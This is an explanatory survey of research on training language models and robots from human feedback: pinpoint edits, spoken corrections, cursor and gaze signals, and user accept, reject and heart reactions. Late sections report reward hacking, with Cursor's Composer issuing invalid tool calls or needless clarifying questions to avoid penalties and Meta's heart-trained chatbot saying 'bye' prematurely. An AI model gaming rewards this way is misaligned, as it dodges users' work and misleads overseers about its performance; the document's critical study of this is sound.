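When two answers are written separately, one is rarely better in every respect. Suppose one draft of the refund letter is warm and allows 14 days to appeal, while the other is stiff and allows 30. If the clerk picks the warm draft, the developer's model learns to prefer the 14-day deadline along with the warm tone. If she instead marks the deadline as wrong and the model rewrites only that passage, the original and the rewrite differ only in the deadline.

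The formula behind DPO shows how this focuses the training. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the log-probability of a letter is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. DPO compares these sums for the preferred and rejected letters. If both letters are identical up to the deadline, everything before it cancels:

log π(new letter) − log π(old letter) = log P("30") − log P("14") + the difference over the words that follow

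The words that follow are the same in both letters, so their probabilities usually differ only a little. If the clerk compares two separately written drafts, much less cancels out, so training also adjusts the greeting, the length and everything else that differs.

However, the results suggest that isolating one fault at a time wasn't essential. Pairs of original and fully rewritten answers, which combined several changes, did about as well as the same number of single-passage pairs. The marks may have helped mainly by helping Llama write a better answer without changing the parts that were already good.

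Variety also seems to matter. Training on only the first rewritten passage of each answer gave a rating of 1525, compared with 1620 for training on the same number of rewritten passages from anywhere in the answers.

Very similar pairs can also cause problems. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two letters' scores, so it can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected letter's falls faster. CH-Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes degenerated when they trained it with DPO on single-passage steps. For the rewrites, they used a variant better suited to similar pairs. They don't know whether the method would improve models much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model they tested.

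All four annotators marked the same 100 items, which shows how much the marks depend on who makes them. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. The researchers argue that the annotators may have left out faults they would recognise if someone pointed them out. That is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators to review one another's marks.

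### Short spoken corrections to a robot

A few words can also change what a person's next signal means. In Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), *No, to the Right*, people steered a robot arm with a joystick and spoke to change what the joystick did. Each movement of the robot's hand needs six numbers, three for direction and three for rotation. A joystick supplies only two, so people could send back little information at a time even though they saw the whole scene.

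The system, LILAC, calculates each movement as

movement = B · z

where z is the joystick's two numbers and B is a grid of 6 × 2 numbers that converts them into a movement. The latest instruction determines B. If someone says "tilt down a little bit" while putting a book on a shelf, the joystick starts to control the angle of the book. For a letter, the equivalent would be to say "deadline" and then use a slider to change the number of days.

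LILAC learns B from recorded movements by compressing each one from six numbers to two, then trying to reconstruct the original six. It uses GPT-3 to classify whether an instruction depends on the objects nearby, as "towards the blue marker" does. An instruction like "to the right" doesn't, so one demonstration of it can be used in every scene.

Twelve university students tested LILAC on household tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. Each student did three of the five tasks, twice with LILAC and twice with each of two other systems. One of these worked without a joystick after the first instruction, and the other had a joystick but took no spoken corrections. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead was significant for grasping the object, moving it and completing the task. The students also preferred it on six of seven survey questions.

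Some participants relied so heavily on corrections that they moved the robot arm in one direction at a time. Words such as "rotate" were ambiguous because some people used them from their own point of view and others from the robot's. LILAC also interpreted each correction without reference to earlier ones, so it couldn't follow "undo that".

Later systems need less steering. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot changed its motion an average of 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking, with no joystick. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, used a single written sentence to correct all of a robot's attempts at a task. The system turns a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a small push in that direction at that time, without changing the robot's trained model.

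A robot completed only 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place a familiar object after Kwon and colleagues moved its base. With corrections that took 40 to 80 seconds each to write, it completed all 30. But the method can fix only movements that are too large or too small. In simulation, more than 70% of the instructions that the robots failed involved the wrong object or place, or a missing plan, which a small adjustment can't correct. On the real robot, folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 attempts with or without a correction.

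A correction can also do harm when a system applies it too widely. In one simulated task with a microwave, a one-sentence correction fixed five of nine failed attempts but caused eight of the 41 that had succeeded without it to fail. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how well other people's would work.

Kwon and colleagues' system only replays a correction. In Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, a language model turns each correction into a written rule or piece of code and uses it when programming later tasks. Six people taught a robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then a box on a shelf. Without the stored rules, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the rules from each person's own earlier session, it needed 0.83, and three of the six didn't have to correct it at all.

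Chen and colleagues also compared corrections from human experts with corrections written by a model. Over eight tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of trials after expert corrections and 38% after the model's. Both kinds of correction worked equally well on two simple tasks, moving a banana and a block, but the experts' corrections worked better on the other six.

### Where the standard came from

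In the video experiment, participants could check whether a description was right by watching the clip. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to make a robot follow a preference the researchers chose, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. When everyone has the same target, researchers can compare forms of feedback without differences in people's aims affecting the result. But such experiments don't test whether people would have chosen the right target themselves.

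The clerk's letter doesn't contain the appeal rule, so if she misremembers it, she could mark a correct deadline as wrong and change 30 to 14. More precise feedback would then make her mistake easier for the model to learn.

CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators a less specific standard, telling them to imagine they had asked the question themselves and to skim the source document. Annotators could mark a passage as factually wrong, but the researchers didn't report whether those marks were correct. The final ratings also came from comparing answers, so the ratings could have improved without the answers becoming more accurate.

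The people in the video study had nothing to gain from a better model. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people who use a model themselves might keep up their effort for longer. The clerk uses the letters, but she might put that effort into their tone rather than their deadlines.

An earlier experiment collected corrections and judgements separately. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), crowd workers marked a mistake in an image caption, corrected it and then rated the corrected caption. They could submit the caption after fixing one mistake even if they thought others remained, and some corrected captions still had errors. A shop could likewise ask the clerk after each edit whether the letter now follows the appeal rule, though she could still be wrong about the rule.

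## Experiments with cursor movements and gaze

Search engines learned from people's behaviour long before chatbots existed. In the 2000s, Joachims and colleagues used eye tracking to find out what people had looked at before they clicked a search result. They concluded that clicks are a biased measure of how good a result is, because people favour results near the top of the page even when lower ones are better. Clicks are more reliable for comparing results. If someone looks at the first two results but clicks the third, she probably prefers it to the two she skipped.

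Until someone edits or uses a model's answer, their eye and cursor movements are often the only signs of what they think of it. Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM to test whether these movements reveal which answer a person prefers.

### Predicting a preference from the cursor

The dataset covers 1,336 tasks by 59 crowd workers. In each task, a worker chose a Wikipedia topic they had probably heard of but didn't know well, asked a language model at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks, two models answered side by side, and the worker rated both answers and chose one. In the other 641, one model answered, and the worker compared each answer with the previous one. About every 0.1 seconds, the website recorded the cursor's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

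Chang and colleagues summarised these recordings in features such as how long the cursor stayed on each answer and how far into the text it went. They used these features to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which of two answers the worker had chosen. They trained it on four fifths of the comparisons and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that every comparison was tested once.

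| Information available to the predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training | 53% |
| Text only, a small trained model | 55% |
| All cursor, gaze and length features | 61% |
| Best features, gaze but no cursor | 61% |
| Best features, cursor but no gaze | 63% |
| Best features, cursor and gaze | 64% |

A prediction from text alone gives about 0.007 bits of information about the worker's choice, calculated as 1 − H(accuracy). A prediction from cursor movements and gaze gives about 0.06 bits, eight times as much, but a worker who says which answer she prefers gives one full bit.

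The 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues apparently chose the 50 best features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Features that matched some of the test choices by luck were more likely to be selected. The predictor that used every feature avoids this problem, and its 61% still beats text alone, though it provides only about 0.03 bits of information.

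Some features may also introduce error because they cover the whole recording, including the time workers spent marking their preference. The rating questions were below the answers, so the cursor may have crossed the preferred answer on its way to the questions. A product without rating questions wouldn't provide that clue. The workers also knew they would have to choose, so they may have read more carefully than people who only want an answer.

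Cursor movements, like search clicks, were better indicators of relative judgements than absolute ones. Chang and colleagues could explain only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave to single answers. They did better at predicting whether a worker preferred an answer to the previous one, with 63% accuracy compared with 52% from text. Part of the difficulty was that workers rarely gave different scores within a session. Even so, a shop would have little basis for using a clerk's cursor movements to decide whether a letter is good enough to send.

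### Why the cursor needs a long answer

People can read a short text without touching the mouse, so the cursor doesn't naturally follow their eyes. In IFLLM, cursor and gaze positions were only weakly correlated for short answers. They were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, because the text didn't fit in its box and workers had to move the cursor there to scroll. The cursor then showed which of the two answers they were reading and, as the text scrolled under it, roughly how far they had got.

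The further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off near both ends. When Chang and colleagues trained separate predictors for answers of different lengths, the one for short answers relied much more on gaze than the others did.

Some workers read steadily to the end, some went back to earlier passages, and some hardly read the answer at all. Workers also read the left answer faster than the right one. A developer who treated a short reading time as a sign of dislike would therefore misjudge fast readers and penalise whichever answer was on the left.

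A 200-word refund letter would probably fit on one screen, so the clerk's cursor movements would give little information about how she read it. They might give more for a ten-page contract, but they would still show only that she had scrolled past a clause, not whether she had read it.

### A guess that teaches more than the choice

Chang and colleagues next tested whether the predicted preferences could improve language models. They first trained eight small models, with one to four billion parameters, to imitate the answers in the dataset. They then trained each model with DPO, using preference labels from a different source in each run. For 300 questions, GPT-4.1 mini compared the answers from before and after DPO and scored them from 1 to 10.

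| Source of the preference labels | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.108 |
| Predictions from gaze, without the cursor | 0.111 |
| Predictions from text | 0.122 |
| Predictions from cursor and gaze | 0.189 |
| Predictions from the cursor, without gaze | 0.345 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. With cursor-only labels, the trained model won 54% of the comparisons and lost 42%.

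Surprisingly, the model learned more from predictions of workers' choices, which were right 63% of the time, than from the choices themselves. One explanation is that the predictor filters out noise. A worker who can't decide between two answers still has to pick one, and ordinary DPO treats that pick like any other. The predictor, trained on hundreds of choices, can assign low confidence when the movements are ambiguous.

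Knowing which predictions are reliable adds information. Suppose half of the predictions are right 78% of the time and the other half are no better than chance. The overall accuracy is 64%, which gives 0.06 bits per comparison under the formula. But if the developer knows which half is which, the average is 0.12 bits.

Chang and colleagues trained on the predicted labels with a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident ones. They used ordinary DPO for the workers' choices because those came without a confidence level. The comparison therefore changes both the labels and the training method. A fairer test would keep the workers' choices and weight them by the predictor's confidence. The training method can't be the whole explanation, though, because labels from text and from gaze were used with the same method and did little better than the workers' choices.

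The other puzzle is that adding gaze made the predictions slightly better but the models trained on them worse. Chang and colleagues suspect that the predictor had fitted noise in the webcam data. Labels with and without gaze gave almost the same gain on short answers, and the difference came from medium and long ones. Both effects may be largely chance, though, because the improvement in prediction was about 1.5 points, close to its margin of error, and cursor-only labels gave the larger gain in only five of the eight models. There is stronger evidence that cursor-only labels gave a larger gain than the workers' own choices, since this happened in seven of the eight.

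The same model's score can vary between sets of comparisons. OLMo2 1B scored 4.23 before DPO in one set and 4.62 in another, apparently because GPT-4.1 mini's score for an answer depended on the answer next to it. These shifts nearly cancel out across the eight models, whose average score before DPO stayed between 4.84 and 4.89.

Chang and colleagues also paid crowd workers to check GPT-4.1 mini's scores on 30 questions for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Two people rated each answer after looking up one of its claims online. Training the model on labels from the cursor and gaze raised their ratings by 0.38 points on average. Training it on labels from text lowered them, by 0.41 points according to one table in the paper and 0.05 according to another. The correlation between the two people's overall ratings was only 0.25 for one method and 0.35 for the other. GPT-4.1 mini's scores on these questions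 rose by the same average, 0.47, with both methods, so they didn't show the difference found in the workers' ratings. The check didn't include the cursor-only labels, which had produced the best result.

Even if the result holds up, researchers would still need to ask people for their preferences. The predictor was trained on cursor movements from workers who had stated their preferences, so it extends those judgements to more comparisons. It also needs someone to read every new pair of answers, whereas an ordinary reward model can score text that nobody has read.

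The judgements it extends are also unreliable on factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues chose topics that workers didn't know well and models that seldom made obvious mistakes, so a worker could easily prefer an answer with a wrong date. A predictor trained on the judgements of clerks who don't know the appeal rule would be unreliable on that rule for the same reason.

### What a long look means

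Chang and colleagues attribute the importance of reading time to people spending longer on answers they like. A laboratory study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite. It recorded the eye movements of 24 people who read two answers to a question, one after the other, then rated them and chose between them. On rejected answers, the readers spent more time per word, took a longer first look at each word, and looked at each word more often than on preferred answers. All three differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

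The two findings are compatible because one concerns total time and the other time per word. Preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer. A reader might take 35 seconds to read a good answer of 70 words, at 0.5 seconds per word, but only 27.5 seconds to read a clumsy answer of 50 words, even though she reads it more slowly, at 0.55 seconds per word. A developer who knows only that the clerk spent a long time on a letter can't tell whether she enjoyed it or struggled with it.

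Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the "rejected" labels in this analysis from the original dataset, where other people had supplied them, so the 24 readers may not have rejected the same answers. The study therefore shows that readers slow down on answers that someone else disliked, perhaps because the sentences are harder to read.

A comparison with predicted gaze partly supports this explanation. The researchers used a program that estimates from the text alone how long people will look at each word. It also predicted longer reading times for the rejected answers, although the difference was smaller than with real readers. For the first look at each word, the predicted difference was slightly larger. Some of the effect must therefore come from the text rather than from a particular reader's opinion of it. But in a smaller set of answers with unanimous annotations, the differences were still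 significant for real readers and not in the predictions, so real gaze may contain information that the program can't estimate from the text.

### Gaze that nobody measured

Predicting gaze is much cheaper than recording it with an eye tracker, and researchers have used predicted gaze to improve reward models. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called GazeReward, in which a separate program reads the prompt and the answer and predicts, for instance, how long a person would look at each word. A small network converts these predictions into the format the reward model uses for words. The reward model then scores the answer using both the text and the predicted gaze.

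The researchers tested several versions on two sets of human preferences. The table shows the accuracy of each reward model without predicted gaze and with the version that worked best.

| Base model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% |

The paper reports gains of over 10%, but these are relative. The largest gain on these two datasets, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is 9.1 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. Picking the best version by its test result also makes the method look better than it is, because the test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs. Still, every version beat its baseline on both datasets. On a third benchmark, RewardBench, the Mistral model rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, but its baseline was below the 50% expected from guessing.

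GazeReward used programs to predict gaze from text instead of measuring anyone's gaze, so it doesn't show that human gaze improves a reward model. The programs had learned from people reading ordinary texts, not from people judging a model's answers. Their predictions depend only on the text, which the reward model already has, so they can't contain any information about people's preferences that the text doesn't.

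Predicted gaze can still make that information easier to find. Each reward model was trained on only about 6,000 pairs, so it may have helped to supply an estimate of which words slow readers down instead of leaving the model to learn this from the pairs. If so, lists of word lengths and frequencies might help too, and trying them would be a useful test. Predicted gaze would also be the same for every clerk who opened a given letter, so it couldn't show that one of them had paused at the deadline.

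Studies often use predicted gaze in place of real gaze. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025), a review of language models that use eye tracking, lists 23 studies, of which only eight used real gaze. Both of the studies on aligning models with people's preferences used predicted gaze. The review attributes this to expensive equipment, privacy concerns and the usual lack of gaze data once a model is in use.

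### The last glance and the hesitation before it

Real gaze can predict a choice quite well just before someone makes it. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed each of 30 people 60 pairs of AI-generated images, along with the text prompt used to generate each pair. Participants chose the better image with the arrow keys, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A laboratory eye tracker recorded where they looked.

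People took 11 seconds per choice on average. For most of the last four seconds, they looked about equally at the two images. About one second before pressing the key, their gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose, and when they pressed it they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern the gaze cascade.

Where a person looked last was enough to predict their choice with 76% accuracy. Without this last look, the other measures predicted it with 68% accuracy, or about 0.09 bits of information per choice. This signal was weak because people looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other (2.30 seconds versus 2.13). Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that training reward models on gaze without explicit labels may be premature. The strongest evidence arrives only one second before the person presses the key, so a developer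 gains little by using gaze instead of waiting for the keypress.

Gaze may be more useful for showing how sure someone was. People in this experiment switched between the images more often when they were unsure, 0.38 times per second at low confidence and 0.31 at high confidence. The total number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time alone and 55% for always guessing "not high". The total grows with the time a person takes, so the 66% doesn't come from the rate of switching alone.

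A developer could use this to give hesitant choices less weight or to ask a second person about them. It might also supply the confidence levels that the workers' own choices lacked in the IFLLM training runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose such uses but didn't train a model to test them. Confident workers can also be wrong. A clerk who firmly but mistakenly believes that customers have 14 days to appeal won't hesitate over the deadline.

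Eye tracking could also help a developer interpret a deadline that the clerk left unchanged. If she never looked near it, the developer shouldn't count it as approved. But this requires a precise tracker. The laboratory tracker was off by 0.76 degrees on average, which is about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away and could easily be more than a line of text. In the reading study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had to correct for recorded positions that drifted onto the wrong line. Even a perfect tracker would show only that the clerk saw the number, not that she checked it against the rule, which isn't in the letter.

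### Typing with the eyes

In the experiments described so far, researchers tried to infer a preference from where people happened to look. *X2T* (2022) describes an interface that lets people who can't use a keyboard type with other kinds of deliberate input, such as looking at something in view of a webcam. When the interface gets something wrong, the user presses backspace, and the interface learns from this that it misread the input.

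Twelve people tested the gaze version. The researchers also ran the method on recorded handwriting from 60 people and in a pilot with one person who had a brain–computer interface. Because the handwriting was recorded, that test couldn't show how people would adapt to an interface that was learning from them. The researchers started from basic interfaces that suited their questions rather than the best gaze trackers or handwriting recognisers available.

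A backspace carries at most one bit, like the clerk's reject button, but it is much easier to interpret. The typist knows which word she meant and sees the mistake immediately. She may occasionally change her mind about the word, but she usually has only one reason to delete it, whereas the clerk could reject a letter for several. She is also the best judge of what she was trying to type, so her corrections would rarely differ from an overseer's verdict. The clerk's corrections don't have this advantage because someone else sets the appeal rule.

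### The cost to privacy

When the clerk edits a letter, she chooses what to send back, but a recording of her cursor or eyes also includes everything she did while deciding. IFLLM workers had to spend 90 seconds on a topic, which at ten records per second produces 900 cursor positions and 900 gaze estimates. Browsers ask for permission before a website can use the webcam, but a website can record the cursor without asking.

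Chang and colleagues obtained their workers' consent, recorded no video and removed worker IDs before releasing the data. They warn that their results may encourage companies to track people's cursors or eyes without consent. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that someone could secretly infer preferences from gaze and then manipulate people.

The clerk may be less free than a paid volunteer to refuse tracking, since her employer controls the computer. A developer can use the log to help guess which letter she prefers, but a manager can also use it to see how long she spent on each one. If she knows this, she may scroll to the bottom of every letter to look thorough, and the cursor data would no longer show how far she had read. Asking her which of two letters she prefers would take a moment, but it would give the developer a clearer answer and let her see what she is sharing.

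## Training products on what users accept and keep

A company whose product suggests text or code can record what users do with each suggestion. Each record is weak evidence of the suggestion's quality, but a popular product collects millions a day. Whether that volume makes up for the weakness depends on why the evidence is weak.

### Accept, reject or show nothing

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day, though only requests that lead to a visible suggestion can produce an accept or a reject.

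The model also has to learn when to show nothing, because unwanted suggestions are distracting and the programmer's next action is sometimes impossible to predict. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

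Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself, using reinforcement learning. Jain illustrates the method with three rewards: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. At 40% the model earns 0.15 on average by making the suggestion, and at 10% it loses 0.15. Showing nothing earns zero, so a model that maximises its reward makes a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. A company could set a different threshold, t, by using rewards of 1 − t and −t, which give an expected reward of p − t. The choice of 25% implies that one accepted suggestion is worth the annoyance of three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion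 and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

Cursor uses a policy gradient method to raise the average reward. For each suggestion, the method finds the change to the model that would make this suggestion more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. Accepted suggestions become more probable and rejected ones less. The overall update is

average of [reward × gradient of log π(suggestion)]

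where π(suggestion) is the probability that the model gives to the suggestion. The average has to be over suggestions from the model that Cursor is training. Suppose the model offers a long completion 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and programmers usually reject the long one. After an update, it offers the long one only 20% of the time. If Cursor kept using the old log, 90% of the examples would still be about the long completion, and the model would learn little about the short one that programmers now mostly see. The log would also say nothing about completions that only the new model writes. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users before taking the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

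The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected far fewer. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, programmers would have accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions and rejected 70. The new model would have made 79 suggestions, of which they would have accepted about 30 and rejected 49.

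That benefits people who dislike interruptions. But these are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error, and Cursor trained the model to raise the accept rate. Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code worked or how much of it programmers later deleted.

### Edits that stay in the code

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but not the programmer, so Cursor trains on the reactions of real users. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model.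 It releases the new version if it passes a set of tests.

In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than before. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These are again the company's figures, given without margins of error. An edit that stays is better evidence of quality than a press of the Tab key, because the programmer has had time to run the code, but it may also stay because nobody looked at it again.

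The training also led to two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and Composer would succeed at a task only 20% of the time. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 points on average, while an invalid call loses nothing because the example is thrown out. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

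In the second case, Composer could avoid a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This behaviour was harder to fix because clarifying questions are sometimes right, such as when a request is ambiguous. But the reward kept favouring questions even when there were already too many, and the share of responses with edits began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

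In both cases Composer could score zero by not attempting the task. The Tab model can also score zero by showing nothing, but this is intentional, because showing nothing is the right choice when the programmer will probably reject the suggestion. A broken command, however, doesn't help someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in a simulation, but also more likely to be caught, because people trying to get work done will complain. Each hack then acts as a bug report. The argument is convincing for faults that people notice, such as a pointless question. But an edit that runs correctly today and exposes customers' passwords next month stays in the code and earns a reward in the meantime.

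### How often people react to a chatbot

Chatbots get much less feedback, because people can read an answer and leave without pressing anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 developers who used a programming assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of the Meta AI chatbot add a heart to about one in 1,000 of its messages.

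Users also give feedback in their messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used WildFeedback, a set of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction.

| Signal | How often it occurs |
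|---|---|
| Heart, Meta AI | 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
| Thumbs up or down, Cider Chat | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Positive feedback in words | 1.25% of users' messages |
| Satisfaction, WildFeedback | 5% of conversations |
| Dissatisfaction, WildFeedback | 12% of conversations |

The people who react aren't typical either. Hearts on Meta AI are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mainly from those conversations, even if most people use the chatbot for something else.

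Rare signals can still provide a lot of information in total. If one message in 1,000 gets a heart, each heart carries about 10 bits and each message without one about 0.0014 bits. The average is only 0.011 bits per message, but a million messages provide about 11,000 bits. However, this information is about why people press the heart, which may differ from what makes an answer good.

### Learning from complaints

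DRIFT uses the complaints because there are more than twice as many of them. The model first trains on 491 cases in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision. Then, for each complaint, DRIFT labels the answer the user disliked as rejected. The model writes a new answer after seeing the complaint and an instruction to do better, and DRIFT labels this one as preferred. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the improved model writes new preferred answers for the next round.

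If the clerk complains that the appeal period should be 30 days, the new letter will probably give 30 days, so her complaint supplies the missing comparison just as an edit would. But if she complains only that the letter is stiff, the new one may be warmer and still give 14 days, and nobody checks that the preferred answer is better.

Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on two Qwen2.5 models. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, DRIFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3. Two other methods did worse. One, which took its preferred answers from conversations where users were satisfied, lowered both scores by at least six points.

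More complaints made little difference. The two models reached 51.1 and 58.4 with about 4,000 complaints, and adding 7,000 more improved one by 0.6 points and did not improve the other. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, much of the gain disappeared after correcting for answer length. The smaller model's corrected win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.1% after the 491 revised cases and reached 42.7% with DRIFT. Both benchmarks use automatic scoring, so the study doesn't show whether the users who complained would have liked the new answers.

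In an earlier attempt to learn from such messages, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users disliked, then trained on the rewrites. DRIFT describes the benefit as limited to short tasks, with little gain on WildBench. Liu and colleagues also found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, possibly because some people praise a chatbot for doing what it should have refused.

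### When no reaction doesn't mean no

Most answers get no reaction, and a developer has to decide what that means. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this problem for signals such as copying an answer, and propose a method called ImplicitRM. It assumes that someone copies an answer only if they like it and it is the kind of answer they would copy. People may copy a factual answer into a report, for example, but few copy a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed.

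Let y be the probability that she likes an answer and t the probability that she would copy it if she did. If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it anyway is

y · (1 − t) / (1 − y · t)

A user might have an 80% chance of liking each response and never copy one she dislikes. If she copies 90% of the factual answers she likes, then not copying one lowers the chance that she liked it to 29%. If she copies only 10% of the chats she likes, not copying one lowers the chance only to 78%. A developer who treated every uncopied chat as disliked would therefore be wrong 78% of the time.

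ImplicitRM trains one predictor for y and another for t. It uses their current estimates to calculate the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer, then retrains both predictors with those probabilities as labels. The researchers tested it on three datasets with explicit ratings, hiding some of the positive ratings to simulate people who liked an answer but didn't react. The table shows how much of the variation in the original ratings each method explained.

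| Dataset | No reaction counted as dislike | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 79% |

The correction matters most when people rarely react. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead was about 65 percentage points when 10% of the liked answers got a reaction, and about 10 points when 90% did.

The paper proves that the method is unbiased if its probabilities for the uncopied answers are correct, but a log of copies can't guarantee that. The log shows only how often people copy an answer, which is the probability that they like it multiplied by the probability that they copy an answer they like. That rate is 8% whether 80% of people like the answer and 10% of those copy it, or 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. Swapping the method's two predictors would therefore fit the log equally well. The method needs some other basis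 for attributing a difference to liking rather than to habit, and simulated reactions can't show whether real logs provide one.

A more cautious option is to leave unclear reactions out. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small model on users' reactions, labels a reaction only if it gives a clear verdict on the result. Silence, settling for an answer, and thanking the assistant for its effort don't count as clear verdicts.

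ImplicitRM also treats every copy as proof that the person liked the answer. The paper leaves accidental clicks as a problem for later work, but sincere mistakes are harder to correct. If the clerk copies a letter into an email without realizing that its 14-day deadline is wrong, the method counts the letter as good with complete certainty, regardless of its estimate of how often she copies letters.

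### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million messages to predict whether a user would add a heart. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the rate at which real users gave hearts. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

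The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on the judgements of trained annotators. They differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users sent at least a million prompts to each version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
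|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats several prompts from one person as independent. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held steady, but the version with 28% more hearts lost 16% on helpfulness, and safety fell somewhat in both versions. They attribute the trade-off to a limited training budget, in which effort put into one reward leaves less for the others.

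The goodbyes show how a model can exploit an accurate reward model. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one, though the goodbye was usually not the reason for the heart. But P[Love] also gave high scores to goodbyes that came too early. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting by wishing them a wonderful day, and the version with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said "bye" to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. P[Love] had predicted hearts well for ordinary chatbots because none of them had learned to get hearts by saying goodbye.

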